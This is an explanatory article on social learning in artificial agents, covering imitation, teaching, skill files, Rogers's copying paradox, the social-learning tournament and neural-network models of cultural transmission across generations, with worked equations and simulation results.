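# Social learning among artificial agents: how AI systems learn by imitation, teaching and communication

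## What is social learning between artificial agents?

Social learning is learning that uses the behaviour, outputs or messages of another agent. The term comes from the study of animals. *Predator or provider*, an article on how wild animals respond to people, gives the usual biological definition: learning "facilitated by observation of, or interaction with, another individual or its products". The inclusion of products is important for computers because one program can learn from a file that another wrote, as well as by watching it act, so the two never have to run at the same time. Researchers have built artificial populations that learn in these ways since about 1990, first with very small neural networks and now with large language models, which learn to produce language from huge amounts of text.

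### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a program that observes a situation, acts in it and earns a score for the result. The simple agent in *Cultural Transmission Between and Within Generations* (Acerbi and Parisi, 2006) moves around a square that holds 50 edible and 50 poisonous mushrooms. Ten input numbers encode where the nearest mushrooms of each kind are, and three output numbers set the direction and speed of the next move. An edible mushroom adds a unit of energy, a poisonous one removes a unit, and the agent's life ends after 500 moves.

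An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, a web of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths, called weights, are adjustable numbers that store what the network has learned in training. Acerbi and Parisi give each newborn agent random weights between −5 and +5, so it has no useful policy at first. A language model also stores its training in weights, though it has vastly more of them. It also has a context, the working memory it uses during one task, which contains things such as the instructions, the conversation so far and the text of any file it has opened. The context changes what the model does without changing its weights.

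Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that earn more reward become more likely. Reward is a number, like the units of energy above. In the standard formulation, which *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* sets out, the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent has to come across some reward before it can learn from it, so if reward is rare, it may search for a very long time. If it finds a mediocre source early, it may keep returning there and never discover a better one. Learning from others is appealing largely because it can shorten this search.

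### Learning alone and copying: the door code

Individual learning means learning from one's own trials and their results, without information from other agents. In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) write an agent's new internal state as h = f(e, d), where e is what the agent observes of its environment and d is the information it receives from other agents. Without d, the agent learns only individually. Most agents that can see their peers learn both individually and from others.

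Suppose a door opens with a six-digit code. There are 1,000,000 possible codes, and a wrong guess rules out only that code. An agent that tries them without repeating any needs about 500,000 guesses on average. A second agent can learn the code by watching the first one enter it once.

Ten agents working alone will make about five million guesses between them to find the code, while one searcher and nine watchers need about 500,000 guesses and nine observations. Measuring only the watchers' effort would leave out the search and make the code seem almost effortless to find. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, avoid this mistake in their experiments with language models by counting every token, or small unit of text, that the whole population uses. This total includes the tokens the discoverer of a useful procedure uses to search for it once, and those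 the copiers use to acquire and apply it.

A copied code can also go out of date. If the owner resets the lock overnight, every agent that learned the code by watching has six useless digits and faces the same half-million guesses as a newcomer. The agent can't tell from the digits that the code has changed, so it finds out when it tries them and the door doesn't open.

Even a partial copy can greatly reduce the number of guesses needed. Knowing the first three digits of the door code leaves 1,000 possibilities, or about 500 guesses on average. In *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, Belew (1990) simulated an even weaker form of help. Individuals had to find the one correct setting of 20 connections, each either present or absent. There are 1,048,576 combinations, nearly as many as for the door code. Each individual inherited some settings and guessed the rest. The children of a successful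 guesser received a hint that raised their chance of guessing each remaining connection correctly from 50% to 60%. These gains multiply, so with ten connections left to guess, the chance of getting them all right rises from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 165.

An agent can benefit from another agent without learning from it. For example, an agent that follows another through an open door gets in, but it will be no more able to get in alone the next day. *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* therefore uses a separate term, recall, for the ability to reproduce an expert's behaviour after the expert has gone.

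Social learning is harder to identify in language-model agents. Ferrarotti and colleagues point out that the agents in earlier multi-agent research started with no prior knowledge, while a language model already has a great deal of knowledge from its training, including expectations about social behaviour. Before concluding that a model learned the code from a peer, an experimenter has to make sure that the model did not already know it.

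### Imitation, emulation, teaching and communication

Imitating another agent means reproducing its actions, here by pressing the same keys in the same order, while emulating it means reproducing the result by any available means. Emulation is almost no help with the door, because an open door shows that some code works but not which one.

In other tasks, the result is all a learner needs to see. In *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2010) put a peanut at the bottom of an upright tube, out of a chimpanzee's reach. It can get the peanut by carrying water in its mouth and spitting it into the tube until the peanut floats up. In an earlier study, only 7 of 44 chimpanzees had worked this out. The researchers let some chimpanzees watch another chimpanzee spit, and let others watch a human pour water from a bottle. The second group had no bottle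 to pour from, so they had to come up with spitting themselves. Both demonstrations increased success, and the researchers found no difference between them, so seeing the spitting apparently added nothing to seeing the water rise.

Biologists care about the difference between copying actions and copying results because some of them think only copying actions is faithful enough for knowledge to build up over generations. The difference also matters in practice for artificial agents, since a robot with wheels cannot reproduce the steps of a robot with legs but can try to reach the same place.

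Teaching here means that the teacher's outputs serve as training targets for the learner, and the teacher need not intend anything. In Acerbi and Parisi's mushroom world, both networks receive the same input, and a learning rule adjusts the learner's weights to shrink the gap between their outputs. Acerbi and Parisi modelled this on imitation, so teaching and imitation overlap. Teaching differs in that an external training procedure does the copying and leaves the result in the learner's weights. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, applies the same principle to today's language models.

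In communication, agents learn from messages. An agent that reads the six digits in a note needs no demonstration, and a message can convey information that is hard to demonstrate, such as a warning about a poisonous mushroom. But the sender and receiver must share a language, and the receiver has to cope with messages that are wrong. Ferrarotti and colleagues reserve the term "interactive learning" for communication in which each agent is a source and a receiver at the same time.

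### Where the knowledge is stored

*AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in AI systems, sorts the places where a system can store memories into its weights, its context and external storage such as files.

Information that training stores in an agent's weights stays there, and the agent can use it in every later task without looking it up. But nobody can find a single fact, such as a door code, by reading the weights, and correcting a stale fact is difficult. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) judge that memory inside the model offers the weakest support for auditing and deletion, and external storage the strongest.

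An agent can use code it reads in a message at once, with no training, because the code is in its context. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) notes that working states of this kind do not carry over to another session unless something exports them. The survey also describes one way to make such knowledge permanent, in which engineers give a teacher model instructions in its context and train a student model to reproduce the teacher's outputs. The student then follows the instructions without seeing them, because training has encoded them in its weights.

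A language-model agent, meaning a large language model that acts through tools, files and messages, can record what it has found in files outside the model, for itself or for others. Many such agents use skill files, which are written instructions that an agent reads before a task and can revise or share. Jha and colleagues observe that because these files are plain text, agents can edit and share them without changing the model. A file doesn't help an agent that fails to open it or misreads it.

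When a network is deleted, what it learned is lost unless another learner has already trained on its outputs or the knowledge was saved in a file. *Learning in the Cultural Process* (Hutchins and Hazlehurst, 1990) tested how far a population can get when only its written artifacts survive from one generation to the next. Its "citizens" were small networks that had to predict the tide from the phase of the moon. Each one started with random weights, studied a single artifact from the previous generation for 3,000 trials, observed the moon and tide directly for 260 trials, wrote an artifact of its own and died. An artifact was just four pairs of symbols, each matching a moon phase with a tide. The 260 trials of direct observation would not have been enough on their own, because the chance of learning the task that way stays near zero below about 1,800 trials.

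In the early generations, the artifacts held nothing useful and no citizen could predict the tide. Later, nearly all could, although they were no better at learning than the first ones. Citizens inherited no weights, so the improvement must have built up in the artifacts. The set-up made success easier, because the citizens came with a shared language and a perfect artifact listed exactly the four cases in the test. The result also depended on newcomers favouring artifacts by competent authors. When they picked at random, progress was slower and weaker, and bad artifacts could dilute what the good ones had preserved.

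### Between generations and within them

A generation is a set of agents that start learning from scratch and may learn from the previous set. Between-generation transmission is learning from agents of an earlier generation, as when developers train a new language model on the outputs of an older one. Within-generation transmission is learning from agents of the same generation, as when several agents working on the same day exchange skill files. The same file can also transmit skills between generations, since agents of the next generation can read it too.

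Biologists distinguish three kinds of transmission, and Acerbi and Parisi adopt their terms. Vertical transmission is from parents to offspring, oblique transmission is from one generation to unrelated members of the next, and horizontal transmission is between members of the same generation. Artificial agents often have no parents, in which case there is no distinction between vertical and oblique transmission.

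Belew's simulated individuals had parents, and it mattered who received the hint. The population did better when a successful guesser passed the hint to its own children than when it passed the hint to two random members of the next generation. Random members were more likely to have inherited a wrong connection, which guessing cannot fix. Passing the hint to sixteen random members worked better than passing it to the guesser's children, though Belew added that a message might well lose accuracy as its audience grows.

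### Origins of the idea

Experiments on social learning in primates go back more than 120 years, according to *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* (Whiten, Harrison and colleagues, 2022). Until this century, almost all of them tested what a single animal learns from one other. The study of animal culture, meaning behaviour that animals learn from one another and that persists in a population, is about seven decades old. Its most famous case began on the Japanese island of Koshima in September 1953, when a young macaque called Imo rinsed a sweet potato in a stream. According to *Food-washing monkeys recognize the law of diminishing returns*, the habit spread to her peers and then to older relatives, and by 1958 the whole group was washing potatoes, now in seawater. Theorists of human culture, among them Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman in 1981 and Boyd and Richerson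 in 1985, worked out how such traits spread alongside genes. For *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box that opens in two steps and gives a reward only after the second. No bee opened it without a demonstrator, even in a colony that had access for three hours a day over 24 days, but 5 of 15 bees learned to open it from a trained bee. The trained bees had themselves needed a temporary reward for the first step.

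Belew brought culture into computer simulation as a third process between individual learning and genetic evolution, which outlives the individual and adapts faster than genes. Belew started from Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan's 1987 model of how learning can guide evolution, and added a hint from successful parents. With the hint, populations found the answer sooner but settled on a somewhat worse genetic solution, because good guessers gain less from inheriting the right settings. A low rate of mutation corrected this. Belew credited Edwin Hutchins with suggesting the idea, and Hutchins and Hazlehurst describe Belew's version as a replication and fuller analysis of a simulation that Hutchins had already run. They also thought that a hint consisting of a single number left out most of what matters about culture, above all the representations that people make and hand on, so they had the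 simulated citizens in their own model produce artifacts. Gabora's *Meme and Variations* (1995) modelled ideas that evolve in a society of interacting individuals. In 1996 Denaro and Parisi trained networks on slightly altered outputs of the previous generation's best performers, and in 2006 Acerbi and Parisi used that method to compare learning from elders with learning from peers.

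## When does copying others beat learning alone?

Copying is less useful in a world that changes often, because copied information can be out of date, like a door code after the owner resets the lock. It is also less useful when most agents copy, because few are left to discover what has changed. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers put these two facts into a short mathematical model, and most later work on the question starts from it.

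### Rogers's model

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) imagined an animal called the snerdwump, whose environment changes occasionally. Some snerdwumps are individual learners, which always find the behaviour that suits the current environment. This behaviour raises their fitness by b, but searching for it lowers their fitness by c. The others are copiers, which adopt the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. Copying does not lower their fitness, but the copied behaviour may be out of date, in which case it has no effect on fitness on average.

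Let p be the share of copiers, u the chance that the environment changes from one generation to the next, and q the chance that a copier ends up with the right behaviour. For a copier to be right, the environment must have stayed the same, which has probability 1 − u, and the copier must have picked someone who was right. With probability 1 − p it picked an individual learner, who is always right. With probability p it picked another copier, who is right with probability q. Once the population has settled down, this gives

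q = (1 − u)[(1 − p) + pq]

and solving for q gives

q = (1 − u)(1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − u)).

Now take b = 1, c = 0.3 and u = 0.1. An individual learner earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, whatever the others do. A copier earns q, which falls as copiers become more common:

| Share of copiers | Copier's payoff | Individual learner's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost 0% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
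| 74% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Agents that earn more leave more offspring, which inherit their way of learning. Copiers therefore spread when they earn more than 0.7 and decline when they earn less. The population settles at about 74% copiers, where q = 0.7. Everyone then earns 0.7 on average, the same as if copying had never appeared.

Slower change doesn't raise the average. If the environment changes in only one generation in a hundred, the mix settles at about 98% copiers and the average is still 0.7. Copiers take over completely and keep the benefit only if the environment never changes. If it changes in 30% of generations or more, even the first copier does no better than an individual learner, and copying never spreads.

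As copying spreads, the population's average payoff rises at first. When half the agents copy, the average is 0.76, but an individual learner can then raise its own payoff from 0.70 to 0.82 by switching to copying, and each switch makes the population's information slightly more out of date. Economists call this free-riding. According to *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, a 2026 review, economic theory predicts that rational agents who can see the results of one another's exploration will explore less than is best for the group. Experiments with people have given mixed results.

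The result became known as Rogers's paradox because people usually credit culture with the success of the human species. Some evolutionary thinkers had even argued that if the capacity for culture evolved by natural selection, it must on average benefit those who have it. Snerdwumps are a counterexample, since selection favours copying among them without making them any better off. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009) point out in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* that the result is paradoxical only because it seems to conflict with the growth of human populations. The model must therefore be missing something that matters in human culture.

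### When copying does raise the average

Rogers suggested that his model might be missing something because its imaginary creatures, called snerdwumps, don't prefer to copy successful individuals, never improve what they have copied, and don't choose between copying and searching based on how good the available information is.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson replied in 1995 that Rogers's result holds as long as the only benefit of copying is that the copier avoids the effort of searching. Copying can raise the average payoff if it also makes individual learning easier or more accurate, for example by letting agents search only when searching is easy. Suppose that in each generation searching lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1 for a random half of the agents and by 0.5 for the other half, so that the average reduction is still 0.3. If the first half search and the second half copy, the searchers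 get 0.9 and the copiers 0.82, for an average of 0.86. Neither half would gain by switching, so free-riding doesn't eliminate the benefit.

Copying can also beat learning alone when agents improve the behaviours they copy, so that each generation begins its search where the last one stopped. Agents can then reach behaviours that none would find in one lifetime. Boyd and Richerson (1996) thought this kind of accumulation was rare outside humans. Young rats, for instance, learn to like a food by smelling it on other rats, but a rat could learn to eat that food on its own.

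Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a simpler remedy in which agents copy first and search alone only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. With the numbers above, a population of these critical learners always ends up with the right behaviour. Copying is enough in nine generations out of ten, and in the tenth everyone loses 0.3 by searching, so the average payoff is 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.97. A pure copier in this population would average 0.9 and an individual learner 0.7, so neither can spread. In *Model 18*, an online tutorial that simulates the strategy, critical learners take over nearly the whole population even though a search succeeds only half the time. Enquist and his co-authors found the strategy stable unless copying is very inaccurate, copying reduces the payoff much more than searching does, or the environment changes very often.

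This solution assumes that checking whether a copied behaviour works does not reduce an agent's payoff. A door code is easy to check, but an agent that copies a slightly harmful diet may not discover the harm for years. If checking reduces the payoff by more than 0.07 in the example, copiers that skip the check do better than those that make it, and uncritical copying begins to spread again.

The benefit of copying can also depend on where agents live. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland placed 6,400 simulated individuals on a grid. When agents copied their neighbours and offspring settled near their parents, copying sometimes spread even though it lowered the average payoff below that of a population that only searched. In other conditions it raised the average. Critical learning (copying first and searching only if that fails) usually prevented the loss, as did searching first and copying only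 after a failure, but under some conditions uncritical copying beat both.

### The social-learning tournament

All these models compare a handful of strategies that their designers thought of. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010) tested many more by offering a €10,000 prize for the program that learned best in a simulated world with 100 possible behaviours. Most behaviours had low payoffs and a few had high ones, and the payoffs changed over time. The competition drew 104 entries.

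In each round, an agent made one of three moves:

- Innovate taught the agent a random behaviour that it did not yet know, along with its exact payoff.
- Observe showed it a behaviour that another agent was using in that round, with a noisy estimate of the payoff and some risk of learning the wrong behaviour.
- Exploit meant performing a known behaviour, and was the only move that earned anything.

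Each move took one round, so copying took as long as searching. Agents had a 1 in 50 chance of dying each round. Agents that had earned more per round of their lives were more likely to become parents of the replacements, which normally inherited their parent's program. An entry's score was its average share of the population over the last 2,500 of 10,000 rounds.

The entries first competed in pairs, and the ten best then competed together under a range of conditions. The entry discountmachine, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, won both stages and used Observe for at least 95% of its learning moves. In general, entries scored higher if they did more of their learning by copying, but lower if they spent more of their time learning by any method. When the organisers rewrote discountmachine so that it could learn only by Innovate, it came last among the finalists. Neither the organisers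 nor their committee of experts had expected copying to do so well. Copying won even though 53% of Observe moves in the first stage taught the agent nothing new, mostly because the agent already knew the behaviour it saw.

The organisers argue that copying succeeded because the agents being copied had already selected which behaviours to perform. An agent that plays Exploit normally performs the best behaviour it knows, so an observer sees a behaviour chosen for its high payoff, while an innovator gets a random one. Under the tournament's payoff distribution, the better of two random behaviours has an expected payoff 1.5 times the average, and the best of five about 2.3 times. In extra simulations without this selection, copying did poorly.

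Timing mattered too. Successful programs learned mainly when payoffs had just dropped, a sign that the world had changed, and otherwise kept exploiting what they knew. The top two entries also trusted old information less. They estimated the current value of a behaviour as

w(1 − p)ⁱ + m(1 − (1 − p)ⁱ),

where w is the payoff they remembered, i the number of rounds since they learned it, p their estimate of the chance that a payoff changes in any round, and m their estimate of the average payoff of all behaviours. For example, if an agent remembers a payoff of 20 from ten rounds ago, the average is 5 and p is 0.05, it now expects about 14.

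Some of the rules favoured copying. Observers could only see behaviours that other agents had chosen to exploit, so what they copied had already been filtered. Each behaviour also had the same payoff for everyone, so a copier never picked up something that suited only the agent it copied. Innovate drew a behaviour at random, whereas a real searcher can often use what it knows to look in promising places. Other rules worked against copying. It was prone to error, and agents could not recognise one another, so they could not seek out a known expert.

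Copying errors helped by introducing behaviours that nobody had deliberately looked for. Without these errors, populations made up entirely of copiers could not keep their payoffs high. But discountmachine still won without them when it competed against programs that sometimes innovated, and its Innovate-only version could establish itself against it only when payoffs had a 50% chance of changing each round.

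The scoring is a more serious limitation, because it measured how well a program spread at the expense of others rather than how well off it made the population. When the organisers ran each finalist alone, the programs that did best in the tournament tended to have the lowest average payoffs. This is close to what Rogers found, since copiers can win a competition while relying on others to search. Someone designing a whole population of artificial agents can require some of them to keep searching instead of letting them compete this way.

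*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) describes a second tournament, which attracted 51 entries and added a Refine move that improved a known behaviour. An agent that copied a behaviour also acquired the improvements others had made to it. Copying was again associated with higher scores, while refining generally did not benefit the agent that did it. Jha and colleagues have since run a version with language models, in which a simple algorithm gained from watching its peers but three language models did not.

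People who do well seem to rely less exclusively on copying than discountmachine does. *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* examines how people performed when they could copy the leading entry, try something new, or do some of each. The best performers mixed the two, while those who almost always copied or almost always innovated had relatively little success.

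### When to copy, and whom

If indiscriminate copying doesn't help a population, animals should copy selectively. Laland (2004) listed rules they might follow, which he called social learning strategies. Three concern when to copy: when established behaviour is unproductive, when learning alone is risky or takes a lot of effort, and when the animal is uncertain. An animal can follow such a rule without knowing that it does, or why the rule works.

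Pigeons seem to follow the first rule. In an experiment in which they had to peck open a carton to get seed, they took food from other birds whenever they could, and some learned to open cartons only when too few others were opening them. Starlings paid attention to other birds' success at finding food only when it was hard to judge a patch for themselves. In another experiment, monkeys could open each of several puzzle boxes in two ways. Researchers found signs that the monkeys copied one another's method on difficult boxes but not on easy ones. Laland considered most of the evidence circumstantial, because few of the experiments had set out to test the rules.

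The rules about whom to copy are more varied. An animal could copy the majority, a rare behaviour, successful individuals or good social learners. It could copy any animal doing better than it is, or copy only when dissatisfied with its own results. Laland also lists copying kin, "friends" and older individuals.

Whom agents copy can make a large difference in Rogers's model. Copiers that could always identify a successful member of the previous generation would earn 0.9 however common they became, provided that at least one agent was still searching. But searchers would earn only 0.7, so selection would keep removing them, and once they had all gone, the next change would leave everyone with the wrong behaviour. Copying the majority would be much worse. In a population that is 74% copiers, every copier is wrong just after a change, so most agents still have the old behaviour. Copiers that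 followed the majority would keep copying it indefinitely, because they would always outnumber the searchers.

Following the group can still make sense if company is valuable in itself. In one experiment, guppies swam a long route to food because the rest of their shoal did, and they were slower than lone fish to switch to a shorter one. Swimming in a group protects a guppy from predators, which may outweigh the energy it would save by taking the shorter route.

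Kendal, Boogert and colleagues report in *Social Learning Strategies* that individuals change their strategies with age, experience and circumstances, and may each use several. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* counts at least 26 strategies documented since the 1980s and argues that a simple process of learning from reward can explain many of them. If so, artificial agents should be able to discover them too.

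### Strategies that artificial agents discover

In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, Ha and Jeong (2023) trained a neural network to get the highest overall payoff in a cooperative game, without giving it any rules about copying. Agents in the game searched a landscape with many dimensions for good solutions. The network learned to copy, to pay attention to common solutions and to neighbours who were doing well, to compare them with its own results, and to balance copying with individual learning. It earned a higher average payoff than all the standard strategies tested, and it also did well in changing environments and on real social networks. However, training rewarded overall payoff, which created an incentive for agents to keep exploring for one another's benefit. That incentive is missing when each agent maximises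 its own payoff, which is the situation Rogers was worried about.

What an agent copies matters, as well as whom it copies. In *Social Learning in a Multi-Agent System*, Noble and Franks (2003) put 25 agents in a small grid world with foods that were easy or hard to get. Shaking a berry bush doubled the harvest, for example, and a peeled stick worked best for getting termites out of their nest. All the agents learned by trial and error, and the researchers added different forms of social learning. In one, a young agent stayed in its parent's square for the first quarter of its life and learned from its own trials there. In the imitation condition, an agent that saw another rewarded or punished learned which action had led to that result and in what situation. In the simulations, simple mechanisms could outperform imitation, depending on the environment. A young agent that only follows its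 parent copies its location but not its actions, so it can still discover a better action than its parent's.

In *Mechanisms of Social Learning in Evolved Artificial Life*, Bartoli, Catto and colleagues asked whether one good teacher is enough. Each of their simulated agents had up to 1,000 traits, and its score was the proportion it had right. Its genes fixed some traits and left others open to learning. Individual learners filled in the open traits at random 50 times and kept the best attempt. Social learners gave each open trait the most common value among their teachers, who came from the previous generation.

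With 500 agents and 500 traits, populations of individual learners took 44 generations on average to get within 10% of their final best score. Learning from one random teacher cut this to 21 generations, learning from everyone to 17, and learning from the best tenth of the population to 14. Learning from the single best agent took 18. On the hardest version, with 1,000 traits and only 100 agents, the best agent ended with 91% of its traits right under individual learning, 93% when agents learned from the single best teacher, and 98% when they learned from the best tenth.

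Having several teachers also protected against faulty transmission. When each teacher's value for a trait had a 50% chance of being lost, populations with a single teacher evolved to rely almost entirely on their genes. In the best agent, only about 10 of 500 traits stayed open to learning, compared with about 250 in populations with several teachers.

Part of the advantage comes from the task, because each trait counted separately and the right value was the same for everyone. Taking a majority vote on each digit of a door code would not help if the teachers had learned codes for different doors.

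Bartoli and his co-authors then moved to a more realistic world in which agents competed for food. Learners adjusted themselves to respond as their teachers would in a set of sample situations. They did better when these situations came from the teachers' experience than when they came from the learners' own.

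## How does one neural network teach the next generation?

In Denaro and Parisi's method, networks learn from the outputs of the previous generation, without reward or inherited weights. Acerbi and Parisi used it in their mushroom world, and other researchers have combined it with genetic evolution.

### One lesson, step by step

A mushroom-foraging agent sees the space in front of it as five sectors. Each sector has one input that switches on for an edible mushroom and another that switches on for a poisonous one. These ten inputs connect directly to three outputs, so learning to forage means finding good values for 30 connections.

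The agent's life consists of ten periods of 50 moves, and it has a lesson before each of the first six. A lesson goes like this:

1. The simulation picks a teacher at random from the five agents of the previous generation that gained the most energy.
2. It gives the teacher and the learner the same input, a random string of ten 0s and 1s. About 16% of the digits are 1s, to match how often an agent would see a mushroom in a sector.
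3. It adds noise by giving each of the teacher's three outputs a 5% chance of turning into a random number between 0 and 1.
4. It changes the learner's weights so that the learner's outputs move closer to the teacher's.

The simulation repeats steps 2 to 4 two hundred times per lesson, so each agent learns from 1,200 examples, usually from several teachers.

Step 4 uses the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. For each connection,

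change in weight = learning rate × (teacher's output − learner's output) × input.

Acerbi and Parisi set the learning rate to 0.3. Suppose that two of the ten inputs are 1 and the rest are 0, and that the learner's weights from those two inputs to its speed output are 1 and −2. The network adds them to get −1. It then turns this sum, s, into a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which gives 0.27. If the teacher's speed output for the same input is 0.90, the gap is 0.63, and each of the two weights rises by 0.3 × 0.63 × 1 = 0.19. The weights are now 1.19 and −1.81, their sum is −0.62, and the learner's output is 0.35. Two more rounds with the same example would take it to 0.43 and then to 0.50. The weights from the other eight inputs stay as they were, because the rule multiplies the gap by an input of 0. (Some versions of the rule also multiply by the slope of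 the logistic curve, which would make the first step here about a fifth as large.)

The learner adjusts its answer towards the teacher's whether or not the teacher's answer would lead it to food, and it learns nothing from the mushrooms it eats. Energy only determines which agents teach the next generation. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024) studies generations of agents that do learn from reward.

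Acerbi and Parisi ran the simulation for 500 generations of 100 agents each and averaged the results over ten runs. In the first generation every network was random, but a few happened to steer slightly more towards edible mushrooms than poisonous ones, and the best five became the first teachers. Over the following generations the population gradually learned to eat the edible mushrooms and avoid the poisonous ones, and then kept doing so.

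### Why it matters who teaches

Denaro and Parisi found that a population could develop behaviour its first members lacked if the teachers were among the best of the previous generation and noise altered the teachers' outputs. Selecting teachers is necessary because the delta rule moves a learner's outputs towards those of any teacher, good or bad.

Cox and Adams (2026), in *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution*, studied agents that each consist of a single artificial neuron with two inputs. The inputs are mixtures of two hidden signals, one easier to find than the other, and the neuron has to find weights that recover one of the signals. When 100 agents learned alone from random starting weights, about 70 found the easier signal and 30 the harder one. Cox and Adams then assumed that the harder signal was more useful, and had each agent switch at random between learning alone and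 learning from another agent by the delta rule.

In a population of 30 agents with no preference among teachers, every agent ended up with the easier signal, including those that had already come close to the harder one. When lessons from better teachers changed the weights more, every agent ended up with the harder signal. In one run, a single agent that had the harder signal led 99 others to adopt it.

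That last result is less surprising given how Cox and Adams set the learning rate. They multiplied it by a(cos φ)ᵇ, where φ is the angle between the teacher's weights and the useful solution, and a and b are constants. The two solutions are at right angles and the cosine of 90° is zero, so the 99 agents had almost no influence as teachers. Cox and Adams suggest that the factor could stand for prestige, trust or even science. But the simulation calculates it from the correct answer, which a real population wouldn't know. Acerbi and Parisi's way of choosing teachers is more realistic in this respect because it uses only the energy that agents have earned.

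### Why imperfect copies help

With 5% noise on each output, about 14% of the examples in a lesson contain at least one altered answer. As a result, most learners end up somewhat worse than their teachers, but a few of the 100 end up better, and those few are likely to teach the next generation. The noise plays the same role as mutation in genetic evolution.

When Acerbi and Parisi removed the noise, the population improved only to the level of the best agents of the first generation. That level was low, because those agents were only the luckiest of 100 random networks. Denaro and Parisi had found that average performance without noise declined from one generation to the next, because no learner matched its teacher exactly and the small losses added up.

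Acerbi and Parisi found that the learning rate also mattered. At a rate of 0.3, a population without noise improved slightly over the generations, which they attributed to larger steps producing larger departures from the teacher's behaviour. It still performed far worse than a population with noise. Imperfect copying apparently helps only when the copies vary enough for some to be improvements, and the best of them become teachers.

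Anzola and Rodriguez-Cardenas (2018), in *A model of cultural transmission by direct instruction*, replicated the mushroom model to test how robust its results were, then added direct instruction, in which communication is explicit and one-way and learners have less chance to question what they receive. They concluded that a population might take longer to find effective behaviour through direct instruction than through imitation. However, if the limit on what counts as inadequate behaviour is loose enough, enough variation could enter the population for very good behaviour to develop.

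Cox and Adams dispute the value of noise, because inaccurate learning is not a helpful source of variation in their models. The results probably differ because Cox and Adams's agents spend half their time learning directly from their environment, where they can find new solutions. The mushroom agents cannot learn individually, so a new behaviour can come only from inexact copying or from a newborn's random weights.

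### What teaching does to inherited ability

The mushroom agents inherit nothing through genes. In other models, each network has a genome that sets its starting weights and stays the same for life, while teaching changes the weights the network uses. In *Modeling the Evolution of Gene-Culture Divergence*, Marriott and Chebib (2016) consider such networks the best attempts up to then to simulate genetic and cultural inheritance together, because the networks store the two kinds of information separately. They also criticise this way of teaching as slow, unreliable, error-prone and dependent on artificial training sessions.

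*The Effects of Cultural Learning in Populations of Neural Networks* (Curran and O'Riordan, 2007) used three games to compare populations that evolved with and without teaching. In both, genes determined each network's structure and starting weights, and the best players had the most offspring. In the taught populations, the best 10% of each generation also taught the next. Each pupil accompanied its teacher through the teacher's games, and backpropagation adjusted the pupil's weights. Backpropagation extends the delta rule to networks with several layers.

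The pupil learned to reproduce the activity of the teacher's last inner layer instead of copying the teacher's moves directly. Curran and O'Riordan treated this activity as the teacher's "verbal" output, following Hutchins and Hazlehurst's work on shared vocabularies. As in the mushroom world, 5% noise altered what the pupil received.

In tic-tac-toe and connect-four, the opponent was a program that looked ahead for its best move, and agents scored more the closer they came to a draw. In blackjack, they played against a dealer with a fixed strategy and scored according to the share of hands they won. Averaged over the whole of each experiment, on a scale from 0 to 1, the scores were:

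| Game | Evolution alone | Evolution with teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.803 | 0.873 |
| Blackjack | 0.473 | 0.494 |
| Connect-four | 0.537 | 0.665 |

Blackjack left little room for improvement, because a player who doesn't count cards can hardly win more often than the dealer. Curran and O'Riordan worked out the taught population's collective strategy and played it for a million hands. It won 43.67% of them, practically the same as the 43.69% for Hoyle's strategy, the best of the five they used for comparison.

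Networks in the other populations could not learn during their lives and played with the weights they were born with, so the table doesn't show that teaching is better than individual learning. A fairer test would give those networks the same amount of training from their own games.

Curran and O'Riordan also tested the pupils before their lessons. At that point, the pupils played worse than the networks that had only evolved, slightly in blackjack and considerably in the other two games. This was because selection acted on how well agents played after teaching. If one newborn would score 0.6 without lessons and another 0.3, but teaching brings both to 0.8, they will have the same number of offspring on average. The second one's worse genes are then as likely to spread as the first one's better genes, so mutations that harm untaught play can build up over the generations.

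Genes that make an agent easier to teach remain useful. For example, a pupil can copy only as many inner nodes as the smaller of the two networks has, so selection favours networks whose inner layers match in size. The population eventually passes on most of its knowledge through teaching. If the teaching stopped for one generation, the newcomers would play worse than networks from a population that had never had teachers. Belew's simulation, in which successful parents gave their children a hint, showed a similar loss of inherited ability.

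Teaching carried no penalty in these experiments, and Curran and O'Riordan warn that the results might be very different if it did. If every lesson reduced a pupil's score, agents that were born playing well and needed fewer lessons would leave more offspring. Over generations, agents would then probably inherit more of what the population had been teaching, a process known as the Baldwin effect.

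Teaching networks may well require few extra resources from an engineer. The Neural Networks Research Group's *Utilizing Population Culture in Neuroevolution*, a Texas project from 1998 to 2000, taught offspring networks to respond like an elder as one of four ways to speed up evolution. None of the four required additional evaluations of how well a network performed.

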